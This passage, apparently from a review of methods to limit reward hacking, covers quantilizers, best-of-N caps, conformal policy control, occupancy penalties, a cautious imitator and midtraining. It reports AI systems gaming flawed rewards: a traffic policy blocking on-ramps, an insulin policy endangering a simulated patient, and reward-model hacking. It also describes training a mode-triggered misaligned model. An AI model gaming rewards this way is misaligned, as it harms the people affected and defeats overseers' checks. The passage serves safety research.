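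Carey tested quantilizers on three games whose scores could be exploited. In a pinball game, a player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey approximated the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human games. In all three games, they did better at the intended task than RL agents trained on the flawed score. But only one quantilizer, in a game about a hopping robot, clearly beat a network that imitated all the human games. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than such a network in the other two games, including pinball, the only game that met the theorem's conditions. Because the trained networks only approximated ideal quantilizers, the theorem's guarantee didn't strictly apply to any of them.

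For long tasks, the cap also has to cover the entire task, because increases in probability multiply across decisions. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of ten decisions can make a whole sequence 1,024 times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to environments with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm uses an explicit model of the environment, which developers don't have for an agent on the open internet.

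### Ratio caps on language models

Developers already use a method similar to the quantilizer called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A reply can't be picked unless it appears among the N, so it becomes at most N times as likely as it was under the model alone. When N is 100, the cap is the same as for a 1 percent quantilizer.

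Such a cap might preserve a lot of ability, since Yue and colleagues' base models solved more problems with many attempts than the RL-trained versions did. With a perfect checker, best-of-256 sampling from a base model would have solved more of those problems than a single attempt by the trained model, using 256 times the compute per answer. A hack that appears in one in a million of the base model's samples would be chosen in fewer than about 1 in 3,900 answers, even if it could fool the checker.

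Reward models are imperfect checkers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N on grade-school mathematics. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that control robots, where a larger N increasingly favored actions with overestimated scores.

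A ratio cap limits how often a bad reply appears but doesn't make the chosen replies good. Kwa and colleagues studied a system that accepts only replies scoring above a threshold. They proved that if the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, then as the threshold keeps rising, the accepted replies end up no better on average than the base model's. Very selective quantilizing would then be wasted effort.

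Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that uses a chi-squared penalty. It accepts or rejects sampled replies so that no single high score counts for too much. They prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows, and on the mathematics problems it kept the accuracy gains that best-of-N lost. They also prove a limit on every method that uses a reward model to select from sampled replies. Suppose a good answer appears once in 10,000 replies and the reward model's typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any such method falls at least a quarter of a point short of always giving the good answer. Rare answers are hard to select safely because a small average error leaves room for large errors on rare replies.

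*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead changes the reward, lowering a reply's score when its reward estimate is uncertain, regardless of the reply's distance from the base model. This could allow an unusual but well-understood answer that a ratio cap would exclude, but it protects only against errors that the uncertainty estimate can detect.

A developer can also add a ratio cap after RL. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) draw actions from the trained policy and reject some that a safe policy would rarely take. The user sets a limit on the rate of violations, and the method uses records of the safe policy's behavior to find the loosest cap that keeps violations within that limit. The guarantee covers the average violation rate, with an allowance for how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different.

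One test of this method used a 14-million-parameter language model that designed sequences resembling biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of the designs soon broke the task's rules. The method controlled this rate, and tolerances above 60 percent slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

A tolerance of 60 percent is far higher than one in a million. Certifying a one-in-a-million risk would take about a million examples even with a spotless record, because the method assumes that the next action could be as bad as possible. A cap applied after RL also has trouble with long replies. A typical cheerful text from Ziegler and colleagues' model was about 22,000 times likelier under that model than under the original, so a cap of 100 on that ratio would accept it only about once in 220 tries. The cap would therefore reject harmless changes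 of style along with dangerous acts.

### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

Small changes to individual actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin than its base policy. Each dose looked ordinary, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less.

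Their theorem applies when the reward used in training, the proxy, is correlated with the true reward under the base policy. If that correlation is r, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, and each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. With a divergence of 99, the proxy gain must exceed about six standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain. Applying the theorem requires knowing the correlation r, which is hard to measure when the true reward is unknown.

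Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with different penalties in four simulated environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
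| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty made the most difference for insulin, where the penalty on actions brought no improvement over the base policy. The traffic policy trained without a penalty raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a highway, which left the cars there waiting indefinitely. Chi-squared didn't always beat KL. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations alone reached −10.24. The table makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because it shows each at the coefficient that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can't see the true reward couldn't choose the coefficient that way.

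Part of the advantage may come from the fact that the KL penalty on actions averaged divergence over steps, which could hide a large total, just as a per-token figure can. A cap on the total divergence of an agent's actions over a whole task would also limit how far its occupancy measure could move.

For a chatbot that writes one reply to each prompt, penalizing changes in occupancy is equivalent to penalizing changes in the action distribution, so Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment compared only chi-squared with KL. The median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, against 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between chi-squared and KL is small, though the chi-squared runs varied less. The researchers expect occupancy to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they didn't test any.

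For such agents, a developer could define a situation by the state of the computer, such as its files and accounts, instead of the text so far. The penalty would then apply to deleting a stranger's files but not to odd wording. But occupancy is hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and used its output to estimate the divergence. That network would probably be least reliable for situations so rare that they never appear in its examples of the base policy's behavior.

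Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on situations also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because their proof covers probability distributions in general, whether the outcomes are replies or situations. Penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence helps more than moving the penalty from replies to situations. The two earlier examples, in which the average reward rose by about 20 with almost no KL divergence, both have a chi-squared divergence of about 100. For any reward with a finite standard deviation, the average can rise by at most the standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

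### An imitator that asks for help

All these limits depend on the reference model. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about unprecedented events shows that an ideal imitator can give too much probability to things the person it imitates would never do. Their remedy is an imitator that keeps every plausible model of the person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

Suppose two models of a cashier remain plausible when the power fails.

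| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the till | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Call the manager | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Empty the till | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

The cautious imitator's probabilities for the cashier's three actions add up to only 80 percent, so it asks a person what to do the other 20 percent of the time.

The imitator ranks models by how well supported they are. It counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true model of the person very probably stays in the plausible set forever. The imitator then never gives an act a higher probability than the person would, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. A policy with a finite budget therefore can't do anything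 the person would never do.

This guarantee is strongest for acts the person would never do. If the person does something once in a million times, a KL budget of 4.6 nats still allows the AI to do it 38 percent of the time. A ratio cap measured from the cautious imitator would limit rare acts too, because the AI's probability of any act would be capped at the same multiple of the person's.

A system that asks for help could be impractical if it asks too often. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if we cube the probability of asking at each step, the sum over all steps is finite. The probability can therefore exceed 10 percent at only a finite number of steps, although the proof doesn't show that this number is small.

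Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a language model. The ideal version uses every computable model of the person, which is impossible in practice. A developer could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but the guarantee would fail if none of them was close to the truth. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approximation where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also needs demonstrators who can be trusted to avoid the outcome in question, and the writers of ordinary web text can't be. Even a working version might limit how far a system could surpass people, since its purpose is to exclude radically inhuman behavior.

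### Improving the model before RL

Developers could also make the unwanted behavior rarer before RL starts. Geodesic proposes doing this through midtraining, which is further training on selected documents after pretraining, and through fine-tuning on examples just before heavy RL. These steps are meant to produce a model that doesn't try misaligned ways of thinking during RL and resists learning them if it does. Unlike a penalty, this could affect a model's reasons for acting even when good and bad reasons get the same reward.

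Lowering a hack's starting rate helps far more under some constraints than others. If midtraining made a hack a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, its maximum rate under a ratio cap of 100 would fall a thousandfold. Under the matching KL cap, it would fall only from 38 to 25 percent. In Geodesic's equations, a lower starting rate only delays a higher-reward hack if there is no penalty.

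Experiments show that this kind of preparation can change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the specification in the documents. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behavior in agents. This is encouraging, but the results may not carry over to RL on difficult tasks, which may reward a model for abandoning the good values that alignment fine-tuning is meant to reinforce.

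Geodesic has also tried to confine bad behavior to a particular setting. Young, a researcher there, describes midtraining Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model, on documents about AI systems that are misaligned only in a special mode switched on by a new token. The experiment showed that misalignment can generalize only within that mode. If this carried over to RL, developers could let a model learn bad habits in a mode they never use in deployment.

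RL can completely override a starting mixture. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), in which a model could initially act as either of two characters. The two sets of test questions were identical except for tags. RL on one set improved accuracy there but cut accuracy on the other set to zero, because the model now always chose the character that the training had rewarded.

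Geodesic says the field hasn't yet seriously tested how far a good starting point can resist such pressure. As one test, it suggests giving a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and seeing whether the habit survives RL.
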